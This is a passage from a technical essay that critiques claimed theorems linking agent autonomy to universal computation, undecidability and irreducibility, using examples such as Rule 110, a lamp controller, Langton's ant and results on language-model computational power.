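Constitutive autonomy is a more serious candidate, because it excludes the heater, which other people build and repair. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, ground the purposes of organisms in closure, and consider closure outside biology highly unlikely. This would give "genuine" a definite meaning, but it would not obviously make a system irreducible, as the *glider* in the Game of Life suggests. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.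 A glider is a pattern of five live cells that continually rebuilds itself as it moves. Beer (2004), in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, analysed it in terms of autopoiesis, Varela and Humberto Maturana's name for the self-production of living things.

In the Game of Life, a glider on an otherwise empty grid moves one square diagonally every four steps. After a million steps it therefore has the same shape and is 250,000 squares further along the diagonal. The Game of Life is computationally universal, so even a self-maintaining pattern in a universal system can be easy to predict. The example is open to dispute, because Froese and colleagues report that some researchers deny that anything inside a computer can be autopoietic (self-producing). Those researchers would need a further argument to show that chemical self-production is harder to predict.

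The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that an organism is "closed to efficient causation", meaning that it makes all of its own working parts, and argued that no computable model can capture such a system. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of their material. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, express Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a formalism equivalent to Turing machines, and see no obstacle in principle to simulating it. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, still call closure non-computable, but they mean only that an algorithm cannot fully describe how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. They accept that computers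 can simulate aspects of living organisation.

Rosen's claim would not support Azadi's argument even if it were true. A computer can simulate an irreducible process, but only by working through every step. If Rosen were right, a computer could not simulate an organism at all, so the question of a shortcut would not arise. The claim also conflicts with Azadi's model, which starts by defining the agent as "a computational system".

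### Irreducibility without a goal

Many people expect Rule 110, which is universal, to be irreducible, yet it does not regulate itself. Nothing in it compares the row of cells with a target or corrects deviations. If one cell of an all-white row turned black, a system that regulated itself as a heater does would restore the white row. Under Rule 110, the black cell starts a pattern that grows one cell to the left at every step and never disappears.

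Because the rule is universal, some starting rows make it simulate a heater and a room. The goal then belongs to the simulated heater. Other starting rows produce other programs with other goals or none.

Rule 110 is only conjectured to be irreducible. Azadi treats its irreducibility as established and cites Cook, but Cook proved universality, not irreducibility. The function from the time hierarchy theorem in the previous section is a firmer example, because it provably meets Wolfram's speed requirement, up to modest factors. A machine that prints the function's values one after another has no acceptable range to maintain and nothing to correct, so it does not regulate itself.

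Any block of a hundred neighbouring cells in a Rule 110 row can satisfy Definition 4 if we treat the block as the agent and the rest of the row as its environment. The block's next state depends on its present state and on the cells beside it, and its edge cells affect those neighbours in turn. If this is enough for autonomy, almost any part of a sufficiently active system is autonomous. The definition doesn't require a system to return to its goal after a disturbance, which is what makes the heater a regulator.

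### A bacterium and a chess engine

Most systems that people call agents are less clear-cut than a heater or a cellular automaton. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Its receptors retain a chemical trace of recent conditions, much like the heater's stored total, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. It also builds its own membrane and enzymes, so it has constitutive autonomy if anything does.

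Nobody has shown that a bacterium is irreducible. Azadi offers a theorem that organisms with several interacting "organic codes" must be irreducible. An organic code is an arbitrary correspondence, such as the one between triplets of DNA letters and amino acids. In the proof, Azadi composes the codes and concludes that the result *can* be capable of universal computation. But composing finite tables produces another finite table, and the genetic code has only 64 entries. A universal machine also needs to apply its rules repeatedly to an unlimited memory. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, note that every physical system has limited memory, and that undecidability proofs in physics all rely on some form of infinity. Missing information about random molecular collisions is enough to explain why a bacterium's exact path is hard to predict.

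A chess engine has a goal, though its programmers chose it. It meets Definition 4 if it keeps results from earlier searches, but Azadi denies that it has genuine agency. It does nothing to maintain itself. Some of its moves are easy to predict, because it has stored the opening or has only one legal reply. For most positions, though, nobody knows a general way to find its move much faster than by running the same search.

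The ordinary board has finitely many positions, so a large enough table could in principle replace the search. For chess generalised to a board of n by n squares, deciding which side can force a win provably takes more than any polynomial number of steps. A method that quickly predicted how a perfect player's games would end would also quickly decide which side can force a win, so no such method exists. In this case, pursuing a goal does make the player hard to predict, because generalised chess is hard to solve.

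### Assumptions that could restore the link

Putting the agent in a difficult environment might repair Azadi's thesis. Azadi proposes that agency needs an environment that keeps producing new information, and measures this by the uncertainty about the environment's next state, given its present state and the agent's action. In Azadi's model, the present state and the action determine the next state, so the measure is always zero. Computational difficulty would be a better requirement, and Azadi's Proposition 4 assumes an irreducible environment.

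A hard-to-predict environment can make the joint system hard to predict even when the agent is simple. Suppose the heater's room contains a stove that adds one degree whenever a certain cell in a Rule 110 row is black. Predicting whether the stove will ever fire can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. Yet if the room starts at the target temperature, the same heater, with the same two constants, keeps it within two degrees of the target whatever the stove does. Its regulation therefore makes the temperature easier to predict.

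This is consistent with a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby. As Rubin and colleagues put it, every good regulator must embody a model of what it regulates. A "model" in the theorem is only a mapping from the states of the regulated system to the regulator's responses, and such a mapping can be very simple. The heater therefore doesn't need to contain a universal computer, even if the room does.

The goal itself therefore has to require the computation. Suppose an agent receives a program and a number t, and must switch on a lamp if and only if the program stops within t steps. Predicting whether a successful agent will switch on the lamp means working out whether the program stops within t steps, and the time hierarchy theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every program.

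This argument works for any goal that encodes a hard problem, provided the agent achieves the goal and does so efficiently. A predictor may easily foresee the actions of an agent that only guesses. If the agent takes t² steps over its task, a predictor that runs the program directly finishes well before it, after about t steps. The argument applies equally to any device that reliably gives the right answers, whether or not it regulates itself. Azadi's Theorem 1 adds the most demanding assumption about the agent's success, that it can achieve arbitrary goals.

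## From autonomy to universal computation

According to Azadi's Theorem 1, an agent that meets Definition 4 and can achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. The undecidability claim depends on this theorem, because anyone who could always predict a Turing-complete agent could solve the halting problem.

The heater from the previous section meets Definition 4 but is not universal, since it can only bring the room to its target temperature. So if the theorem is true, it must depend on the premise about arbitrary goals.

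### Turning an agent into a universal machine

The proof takes a universal Turing machine U and makes the agent imitate it. Azadi does this in four steps:

1. *States.* Assign a different agent state φ(q) to each internal state q of U. Condition 1 of the definition gives the agent its internal states.
2. *Rules.* Suppose that U, in state q and reading the symbol σ, writes σ′, moves in direction d and enters state q′. Then define the agent's decision function g by

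$$g(\varphi(q), \mathrm{read}(\sigma)) = (\varphi(q'), \mathrm{write}(\sigma'), \mathrm{move}(d))$$

Condition 2 gives the agent a decision function. The environment serves as U's tape, which condition 3 lets the agent read and write. The goal is the set of all joint states in which the agent's own state represents U's accepting state.

The agent does not need to be large. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found $U_{15,2}$, a universal machine with only 15 states and two symbols. When this machine reads a 0 in state A, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and enters state B. An agent in state φ(A) that senses a 0 would do the same in its environment and enter φ(B).

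Assigning the states requires an agent that has enough of them. Condition 1 sets no minimum, and the thermostat has two. (Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine can manage with two states if its tape has enough different symbols. This doesn't help the thermostat, because in Azadi's model an action depends only on the agent's state. A two-state agent has at most two actions, too few to write all those symbols.)

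The main mistake is in the choice of rules. The proof is supposed to start from any agent that meets Definition 4, and such an agent already has a decision function, which for the heater is the term $k_i z$. The construction replaces this function with one that imitates U. But condition 2 guarantees only that the agent has a decision function, not that anyone else may choose it. The construction therefore shows that some agents meeting Definition 4 are universal, whereas the theorem is about all of them. The same reasoning would prove that every computer program plays chess, since every program consists of instructions and some instructions play chess.

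The tape needs an unusual environment, one that has room for any number of symbols, keeps each symbol until the agent changes it, and lets the agent return to it. Condition 3 requires none of this. The heater can write to its room only by adding heat, and the room soon loses the record. Azadi's later Lemma 2 requires a "suitable environment", but Theorem 1 does not.

The agent alone is not universal because it has finitely many states, like the control unit of a Turing machine, and the unlimited memory lies in the environment. Only the agent and the environment together are universal. If the same agent has a tape of a million cells, the joint system is finite, and all its reachability questions are decidable. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources, which real systems lack.

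### What "arbitrary goals" requires

The premise that the agent can achieve any goal does not justify the theorem's choice of rules, because the agent need not imitate U to achieve the goal in the construction. That goal is only a set of states, and an agent could enter the accepting state at once, without computing anything.

The premise is hard to interpret. In Azadi's model, any set of joint states is a goal, including the empty set. No agent can reach the empty set, so the premise is never true if taken literally. If the empty set is excluded, the premise can be true, but a small counterexample shows that the theorem is then false.

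Suppose a lamp has a controller with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. While the lamp is off, the controller moves up one position per step until it reaches 2. While the lamp is on, it moves down until it reaches 0. The lamp turns on if the controller is at 2, turns off if it is at 0, and otherwise stays as it is. The joint states form a cycle:

(0, off) → (1, off) → (2, off) → (2, on) → (1, on) → (0, on) → (0, off)

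The controller meets Definition 4 because its next position depends on both its present position and the lamp, its actions come from its own state, and it reads and changes the lamp. From any start, the system reaches every joint state within five steps, so it achieves every goal except the empty one. But it has only six joint states and is far from universal.

If achieving a goal means staying in the goal state, no agent can achieve both "lamp on" and "lamp off" unless someone tells it which one to pursue. A more sensible premise is that the agent can receive a description of any goal and then achieve it. If the goals include running any given program and reporting the result, an agent that can achieve them all is universal, but the premise then already assumes universality.

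Even this premise needs a limit, because one possible goal is to report whether any given program halts, and no computable agent can do that. The limited premise still excludes most systems that people call agents. For example, nobody can give a bacterium a program to run, and a chess engine accepts only chess positions.

### Are weaker machines always predictable?

Azadi completes the proof by contradiction, using a lemma that every behavioural property of a machine weaker than a Turing machine is decidable. An autonomous agent that was not universal would then have only decidable properties, but the construction supposedly lets the agent simulate U, which has undecidable ones. The argument by contradiction is unnecessary, because an agent that can simulate U is already universal. The lemma is still worth testing because, if true, it would sharply separate predictable agents from unpredictable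 ones.

The proof of the lemma covers three kinds of machine. A finite automaton has only a fixed number of states. A pushdown automaton also has an unlimited stack, but can reach only the top item. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the stretch of tape its input occupies. For each kind, Azadi names one or two decidable questions and concludes that all questions about its behaviour are decidable, which does not follow.

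An algorithm can decide whether a linear bounded automaton halts on a given input, because the automaton has finitely many possible configurations on that input. But no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts any input. The textbook proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program p, one can build an automaton that accepts exactly those strings that are complete records of a halting run of p. The automaton checks that the first line is the correct start, that each line follows from the one before, and that the last line is a halt. It can do this by marking symbols on the record, so it needs no extra space. It accepts some string if and only if p halts.

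In the crane example from the first section, it can be undecidable whether any input would make a control program drop the load. This can be true even for a family of programs none of which is universal, provided that inputs can be of any length.

It is undecidable whether a pushdown automaton, which recognises a context-free language, accepts every string. The proof uses the same records, but this time the automaton accepts a string if it finds a mistake in the supposed record of p halting. It guesses where the mistake is and uses its stack to compare two neighbouring lines. Every second line has to be written backwards, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order. The automaton accepts every string if and only if no correct record exists, which means that p never halts. Azadi's agents do not guess, so the linear bounded automaton, which can be deterministic, is the closer counterexample.

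The lemma also assumes that every weaker machine belongs to one of these three classes. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. A Turing machine that halts on exactly the "yes" cases of such a problem is not universal, but no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it halts.

### Language models with unlimited memory

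A weaker version of Theorem 1 still holds. A finite controller can be universal if it is coupled to an unbounded environment that it can read and rewrite. Whether a particular controller is universal depends on its rules and those of the environment, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every controller.

Although Azadi denies that AI systems can be genuine agents, language models provide some of the most detailed examples of this result. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from a limited number of earlier tokens, its context window. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a deterministic model with this limit is equivalent to a finite automaton. He connects Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory, which he assumes is unlimited, and has it simulate $U_{15,2}$. A simple loop fetches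 a prompt from memory, inserts the symbol at the current tape position, passes the prompt to the model and stores the results.

Each of the machine's 15 states has its own prompt. With two symbols this makes 30 cases, or 29 in practice, because one state does the same thing on either symbol. Schuurmans checked all 29 with randomness switched off, and the model answered every one correctly. The loop therefore simulates the machine on any input, however long the run. This is Azadi's construction with a language model as the agent, and here too someone had to supply the rules. Finding a model and prompts that worked took some effort, because other models failed the test and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts containing "if … then … else".

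In this set-up, the programs that parse the model's output perform some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) therefore removes the external memory and uses the text itself as the tape. At each step the model reads two symbols near the start of the text, appends its answer to the end, and moves on by one symbol. The paper shows that 2,027 rules of this form are enough to simulate $U_{15,2}$, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a single prompt, applied all of them correctly. A few of the rules have to append two symbols, because if every rule appended only one, the unread text would never grow and the system could compute no more than a linear bounded automaton can.

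Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and obtained the same result with a Llama 4 model. They also obtained it with networks that had random weights, after training a codebook to translate the machine's symbols into the network's inputs and the network's outputs back into symbols. The universality arguably comes partly from the codebook, since they trained it until every rule produced the correct output. Still, an untrained network pursues no objective, so universality is poor evidence of autonomy.

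### Assumptions about memory and precision

Other theorems concern networks whose weights are chosen for the proof, rather than existing models. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, are universal with the standard form of attention. Their transformers write out intermediate steps and use them to simulate a machine with a few counters of unlimited size. The proof assumes that the network can attend to everything it has written, however long that is. For arbitrary inputs, the network also needs information about the relative positions of tokens. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restricts the weights to three values, but each network simulates a given machine only up to a fixed number of steps, so longer runs need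 a larger network.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many such proofs describe a family of ever larger or more precise models, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. For a fixed model, they show that computational power depends on how the surrounding software handles text that doesn't fit in the window:

| Method | What the system can compute at most |
|---|---|
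| Replace older text with a short summary | What a finite automaton can |
| Move the window along and append one token per step | What a linear bounded automaton can |
| Move the window along and append one or two tokens per step | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Read and write an unlimited external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

A system that only summarises cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. By contrast, Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it uses, though its universality then comes from the Python interpreter.

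Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, partly because rounding makes its record of positions repeat. But for any Turing machine, they can construct an agent with a memory and a few simple tools that simulates it, one step per cycle. Because each agent is built to fit a given machine, this theorem also concerns what some agents can do.

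The memory must be exact as well as large. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) states the conditions: the memory grows with the input, and the agent can retrieve the block stored at a given address. Searching a memory for passages with a similar meaning, as some agents do, does not guarantee such exact retrieval. Universality also does not imply that an agent can produce every possible output. Amer and colleagues treat that as a separate assumption, which needs its own justification.

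The simulation must also be free of errors. Qiao and colleagues tested three models, none of them among the strongest of 2026, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. One of them, GLM4.5-air, solved 73% when it had to answer in a single response and 83% as an agent that stored each intermediate result. The agent's 216 failures included 66 mistakes in arithmetic and 60 in the order of operations. Schuurmans could rule out such mistakes by checking 29 cases, but there is no similarly short list of cases to check for an agent doing ordinary work.

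## From universal computation to undecidable behaviour

Theorem 1 is false, but a finite controller with an unlimited, rewritable memory can still be universal. Azadi's Theorem 2 is meant to show what universality implies for prediction. It concerns the External Prediction Problem, which is the reachability question from the first section. For an agent A, an environment E, a property P of their joint states and a start state $s_0$,

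$$EP(A,E,P,s_0)=1 \iff \exists t:\; P\big(s_A(t),\,s_E(t)\big)=1$$

The agent's behaviour is undecidable for a property P if no algorithm gives the correct value of P for every start state. According to Theorem 2, every agent that meets Definition 4 has at least one such property.

### The proof and its missing premises

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Azadi takes an agent that simulates a universal machine U, using the environment as its tape. For any program p and input x, the start state encodes p and x on the tape. The property holds when the agent is in a state that represents one of U's final states, "accept" or "reject". The agent reaches such a state if and only if U halts, which happens if and only if p halts on x. An algorithm that could determine, for every start state, whether the agent ever reaches such a state would therefore solve the halting problem.

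This reasoning is sound for an agent that imitates U, but Theorem 2 covers every agent that meets Definition 4. Azadi connects the two with Lemma 2, according to which an autonomous agent in "a suitable environment" can simulate a universal machine. Theorem 2 doesn't include that condition. The lemma also relies on the construction from Theorem 1, which replaces the agent's own rules with U's. The "Formal Statement" in the proof of Theorem 2 is a copy of the one for Theorem 1, and its conclusion is that the agent is Turing-complete, not that anything is undecidable.

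The lamp controller from the previous section is a counterexample. It meets Definition 4, and from any start state it passes through all six joint states. It therefore reaches a state with a given property if and only if at least one of the six has that property. A predictor can answer every reachability question about this agent without using the start state.

Azadi adds that Rice's theorem extends the result to any non-trivial semantic property of the agent's behaviour. But Rice's theorem applies when the program varies, and here the agent is fixed and only the start state varies. Suppose the universal agent's environment also contains a flag, either red or green, that never changes colour. Whether the flag will ever be red depends on the start state, so the property is non-trivial, but we can decide it by checking the flag's colour at the start.

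### A version that holds

The argument does prove a weaker theorem:

*There are a fixed agent with finitely many states, a fixed environment with unlimited memory, and a fixed property of the agent's own state, such that no algorithm decides, for every start state, whether the agent will ever have the property.*

To prove it, let the environment be a tape with a marker on one square, and let the agent sense the symbol at the marker. In every start state only finitely many squares are non-blank, so the predictor can receive a complete description. The agent has a reading state for each state of U, a writing state for each of U's rules, and a halt state. It works as follows:

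1. In the reading state for q, the agent leaves the tape alone. If it senses σ, it enters the writing state for U's rule for q and σ, or the halt state if U halts there.
2. In the writing state for the rule "write σ′, move in direction d, enter q′", the agent writes σ′ and moves the marker in direction d. It then enters the reading state for q′, whatever it senses.
3. In the halt state, the agent does nothing and stays there.

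This system takes two steps to carry out one step of U, and each action depends only on the agent's own state, as Azadi's model requires. With the 15-state machine $U_{15,2}$, the agent needs at most 46 states. The property is that the agent is in the halt state.

Suppose an algorithm D could decide, for every start state, whether the agent will ever halt. For any p and x, we could then find out whether p halts on x by writing their encoding on the tape, putting the agent in the reading state for U's initial state, and applying D. No algorithm can do this for every p and x, so D does not exist.

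In all these cases the agent starts in the same state, and only the tape differs. The predictor fails because the environment can contain any program. In the first section's example of the waiting agent, the program was in the agent's memory and the room was trivial. Undecidability is therefore a property of the agent and its environment together, and does not show that the agent is the source of the difficulty.

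The property also has to be simple, which Azadi's definition does not require. Consider a system whose state is a pair of numbers (i, t), where i never changes and t goes up by one at each step. The system has the property when the i-th program halts after exactly t steps. Anyone can check this for a given state by running the program for t steps, yet no algorithm can decide for every i whether the system will ever have the property. The system only counts, so all the difficulty comes from the property. In the theorem above, checking the property requires only seeing which of 46 states the agent is in.

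### Which properties and which start states

By the theorem, some property is undecidable over all start states, but this does not establish whether a particular property is undecidable, or whether it remains so for a narrower class of start states. Langton's ant, which moves over a grid and flips the colour of each square it visits, is an example where both the choice of property and the class of start states matter.

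In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged coloured squares into logic gates, so that the ant computes a circuit's output as it walks through them. With infinitely many rows of gates, the ant can simulate any Turing machine. Some questions about the ant are therefore undecidable, such as whether a given block of colours will ever appear. This proof needs starting patterns with infinitely many coloured squares, although each pattern has a finite description.

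Whether such questions are decidable for finite patterns is an open problem. In every simulation from a finite pattern, the ant has eventually started to build its repeating diagonal line, but Etse (2026) notes in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* that nobody has proved it always does. If it does, a predictor can run the ant until the line appears and calculate the rest.

By contrast, it is easy to predict whether the ant will leave a given finite region, because it always does. Etse proves that no colouring of the region can recur while the ant is inside, so it leaves a region of d squares within $2^d$ steps. For some shapes the limit is much lower. For example, the ant leaves a strip of two rows and n columns within 6(n − 1) steps. A strip with 100 columns has about $10^{60}$ possible colourings, but the ant leaves it within 594 steps.

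### How often prediction fails

Every predictor for an undecidable problem fails in infinitely many cases. If it failed in only finitely many, a list of corrections could fix them all, and the problem would be decidable. However, as Amer and colleagues point out, this gives no lower bound on the average error. The failures could be a vanishing share of all cases.

The share of programs whose halting can be predicted depends on how programs are written. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end. As long as a randomly chosen machine keeps entering new states, its head moves left or right like a random walk, which eventually runs off the end of the tape. For machines with many states, this almost always happens before any state repeats, so a predictor can get nearly every n-state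 machine right by running it for n steps. The argument doesn't work if the tape is unlimited in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory.

In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) avoid such accidents by considering only *optimal* programming languages. A language is optimal if no other language can describe strings with programs that are shorter by more than a constant number of bits. They prove that for any predictor, the share of wrong or missing answers among programs of up to n bits stays above some positive constant for all large n. This holds even if the predictor can toss coins.

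The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity. If the predictor's errors were very rare, its answers would give nearly the right number of halting programs of up to n bits, and a short correction would make the number exact. One could then run all these programs until that many had halted, and find a string that none of them outputs. This procedure would describe the string in fewer than n bits, which is a contradiction because no program of up to n bits outputs it.

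The constant in this theorem can depend on the predictor and may be very small. The theorem also gives every program of the same length equal weight, whereas people choose and build agents for particular purposes. An observer therefore can't use it to work out how often a predictor would fail on the agents people use.

### Why "never" is harder than "ever"

Running the agent in the theorem can confirm that it halts, but not that it never halts. No general procedure can confirm every case in which the agent never halts. If one did, a predictor could alternate between running the agent for one step and running the procedure for one step. For every start state, one of the two would eventually give the answer, so the problem would be decidable, which contradicts the theorem.

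For the same reason, no algorithm can compute how long we must run the agent to learn whether it will halt. If we could calculate, from any start state, a time by which the agent will have halted if it ever does, we could run the agent until then and know whether it ever halts. So for any computable deadline, the agent halts from some start states only after the deadline.

The asymmetry depends on the form of the question, not on whether the event is desirable. Running an agent can confirm that it reaches its goal or breaks a rule. But it cannot confirm that the agent will stay at its goal forever, unless the joint state repeats or there is some other proof. The heater's overshoot has such a proof, since a shrinking bound limits every later deviation. If the agent must keep returning to its goal, running it may confirm neither that it will nor that it won't.

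A long wait can still provide evidence that a program will never halt. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay assume a computable probability distribution over running times. For any k and any program length, they can then compute a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability of less than $2^{-k}$ of ever halting, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumed distribution, which may fit badly if someone has written the program to wait a long time before acting.

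### Agents with limited memory

One objection is that real agents and their surroundings have finite memory. A finite system must eventually repeat itself, so every reachability question about it is decidable. If the agent and its environment together have m bits of memory, a predictor needs to run them for at most $2^m$ steps, storing only the current state and an m-bit counter.

But this method is practical only for the smallest systems. The row of 300 cells in the second section already had about $10^{90}$ states, and a kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2408}$. *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (Perrot, Sené and Tapin, 2024) gives the standard proof that a much better general method is unlikely. Its version of the problem is to decide, given a circuit that turns m bits into the next m bits, whether a certain bit will ever become 1. The circuit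 can describe an agent and its environment together, so this is the External Prediction Problem for finite systems.

This problem is PSPACE-complete. The counter method solves it using a polynomial amount of memory. The problem is also as hard as any other in PSPACE, because a circuit can simulate any Turing machine that works within a limited stretch of tape. The bits record the tape, the machine's internal state, the position of its head and whether it has accepted, and each application of the circuit carries out one step of the machine. A fast way to answer every circuit question would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE, and most researchers think no such method exists.

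*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes the safety of a fixed finite system as decidable but intractable in the worst case. Strictly, the intractability applies to a family of ever larger systems, since a single finite system has a finite table of answers. The problem becomes undecidable again if the amount of memory is not fixed. A universal machine that halts uses only finitely many squares of tape, so asking whether it would halt with *some* finite amount of tape is the same as the halting problem.

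Limited precision has a similar effect to limited memory. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems whose states are real numbers, such as positions or voltages. Whether such a system ever reaches a given target is undecidable in general, because the digits of a single number can store a Turing machine's entire tape. The question becomes decidable for *robust* systems, in which an unreachable target stays unreachable when small enough errors disturb every step. A predictor can then confirm that the system never reaches the target by trying smaller and smaller errors until it finds a size at which the target is out of reach.

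If the errors need not be smaller than $2^{-q(n)}$, where q is a polynomial and n is the size of the question, earlier work puts the problem in PSPACE under some further conditions. Blanc proves that it is PSPACE-complete. This is plausible because an error of $2^{-30}$ at every step makes the binary digits after about the thirtieth unreliable, leaving about 30 bits of memory. The decidability result does not cover an agent that relies on later digits, because such an agent is not robust.

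### Squaring the transition table

A small system has a shortcut that works whatever its rules are. List all the joint states and the state that follows each. Looking up every entry in the same table again gives a table for two steps, and doing the same with the new table gives one for four. For the lamp controller, the tables are:

| Start | (0, off) | (1, off) | (2, off) | (2, on) | (1, on) | (0, on) |
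|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | (1, off) | (2, off) | (2, on) | (1, on) | (0, on) | (0, off) |
| After 2 steps | (2, off) | (2, on) | (1, on) | (0, on) | (0, off) | (1, off) |
| After 4 steps | (1, on) | (0, on) | (0, off) | (1, off) | (2, off) | (2, on) |

As with the heater's matrix, 19 squarings are enough to find the state after a million steps. From (0, off), it is (1, on).

The tables can also answer reachability questions if each entry stores whether the property has held at any point so far, including the start. When two tables are combined, the property held during the full run if it held in either half. With m bits, m squarings cover $2^m$ steps, enough to settle the question for every start state.

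For one start state and one processor, this saves no time, because running the system until it repeats takes no more steps than the table has entries. It is faster with many processors, which can fill in all the entries at the same time. A system of 20 bits has about a million entries, so a million processors could predict its state after a million steps in about 20 rounds.

Each extra bit doubles the size of the table, and a table for 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The heater did not have this problem because its rule is linear. The square of a two-by-two matrix is another two-by-two matrix, so a few numbers can replace the whole table. An arbitrary circuit cannot be compressed this way. Connecting two copies gives a circuit for two steps, but it is twice as large, and evaluating it takes as much work as simulating both steps.

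### Predicting a language model's reasoning

For language models, a similar limit depends on how long the model reasons before it answers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this computation is in *TC⁰* if the precision of the numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *TC⁰* is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and can have any number of inputs. A parallel computer could therefore find the next token in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is.

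Intermediate tokens make a model more powerful, because it can read what it has written and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. For inputs of length n, they prove that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2)$$

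where TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

The first inclusion holds because a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then finds the last token that recorded a write there. The second inclusion holds because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones, so producing t tokens takes about t² comparisons.

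With a polynomial number of reasoning tokens, such transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The size-limited networks in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* also need about one token per machine step. Their number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length of the longest run they can simulate.

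These results limit how quickly anyone can predict the end of a long chain of reasoning. If a single pass of another transformer could always predict the final answer from the prompt, every problem in P would be in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has ruled this out, although researchers believe that P is much larger. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is probably one of the problems in P but outside TC⁰. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot solve this problem without intermediate reasoning.

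Like the P-completeness of Rule 110, this argument concerns only extreme parallel shortcuts, and it depends on an unproved conjecture. The time hierarchy theorem shows, without any conjecture, that a Turing machine can solve some problems in t steps but not in substantially fewer. By the first inclusion, some transformer can solve such a problem with t reasoning tokens, so no predictor can find that transformer's answer for every prompt in substantially fewer than t steps.

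Even when the transformer's reasoning has no general shortcut, a predictor may finish well before the transformer does. If the transformer is simulating a Turing machine for 100,000 steps, producing its tokens takes about five billion comparisons in each attention component. Someone who knew which machine it was simulating could run that machine directly, in 100,000 steps.

All these limits concern the worst case for transformers with specially chosen weights. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not show that training would produce such weights. A trained model may also write a long chain of reasoning about an easy question, and a predictor could work out the answer without following the chain.

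If a model can reason for any number of steps but can read only a limited window of text, memory limits what it can compute. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and Wang that such models can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the window. If the window grows polynomially with the input, these are the problems in PSPACE. A deterministic model with a fixed window must eventually repeat itself, so whether it will ever write a given word is decidable. But a window of 256,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ different texts, so waiting for a repeat is impractical.

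## From undecidability to irreducibility

Reachability is undecidable for the agent in the previous section, which runs a universal machine on an unlimited tape. This alone does not make the agent irreducible, because undecidability concerns whether something will ever happen, while irreducibility concerns how quickly a predictor can find the state at a given time. Azadi tries to connect the two in Theorem 3, which states that if a property P of an agent and its environment is undecidable, there is a set $S_P$ of start states from which the system's evolution is computationally irreducible.

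### The start states in Theorem 3

Azadi defines the set as

$$S_P = \{\, s(0) : EP(A,E,P,s(0)) \text{ is undecidable} \,\}$$

and asserts that it is non-empty. In fact it is always empty. Once the agent, the environment, the property and the start state are all fixed, only a single yes-or-no question remains, and no single question is undecidable in this sense, as Poonen pointed out.

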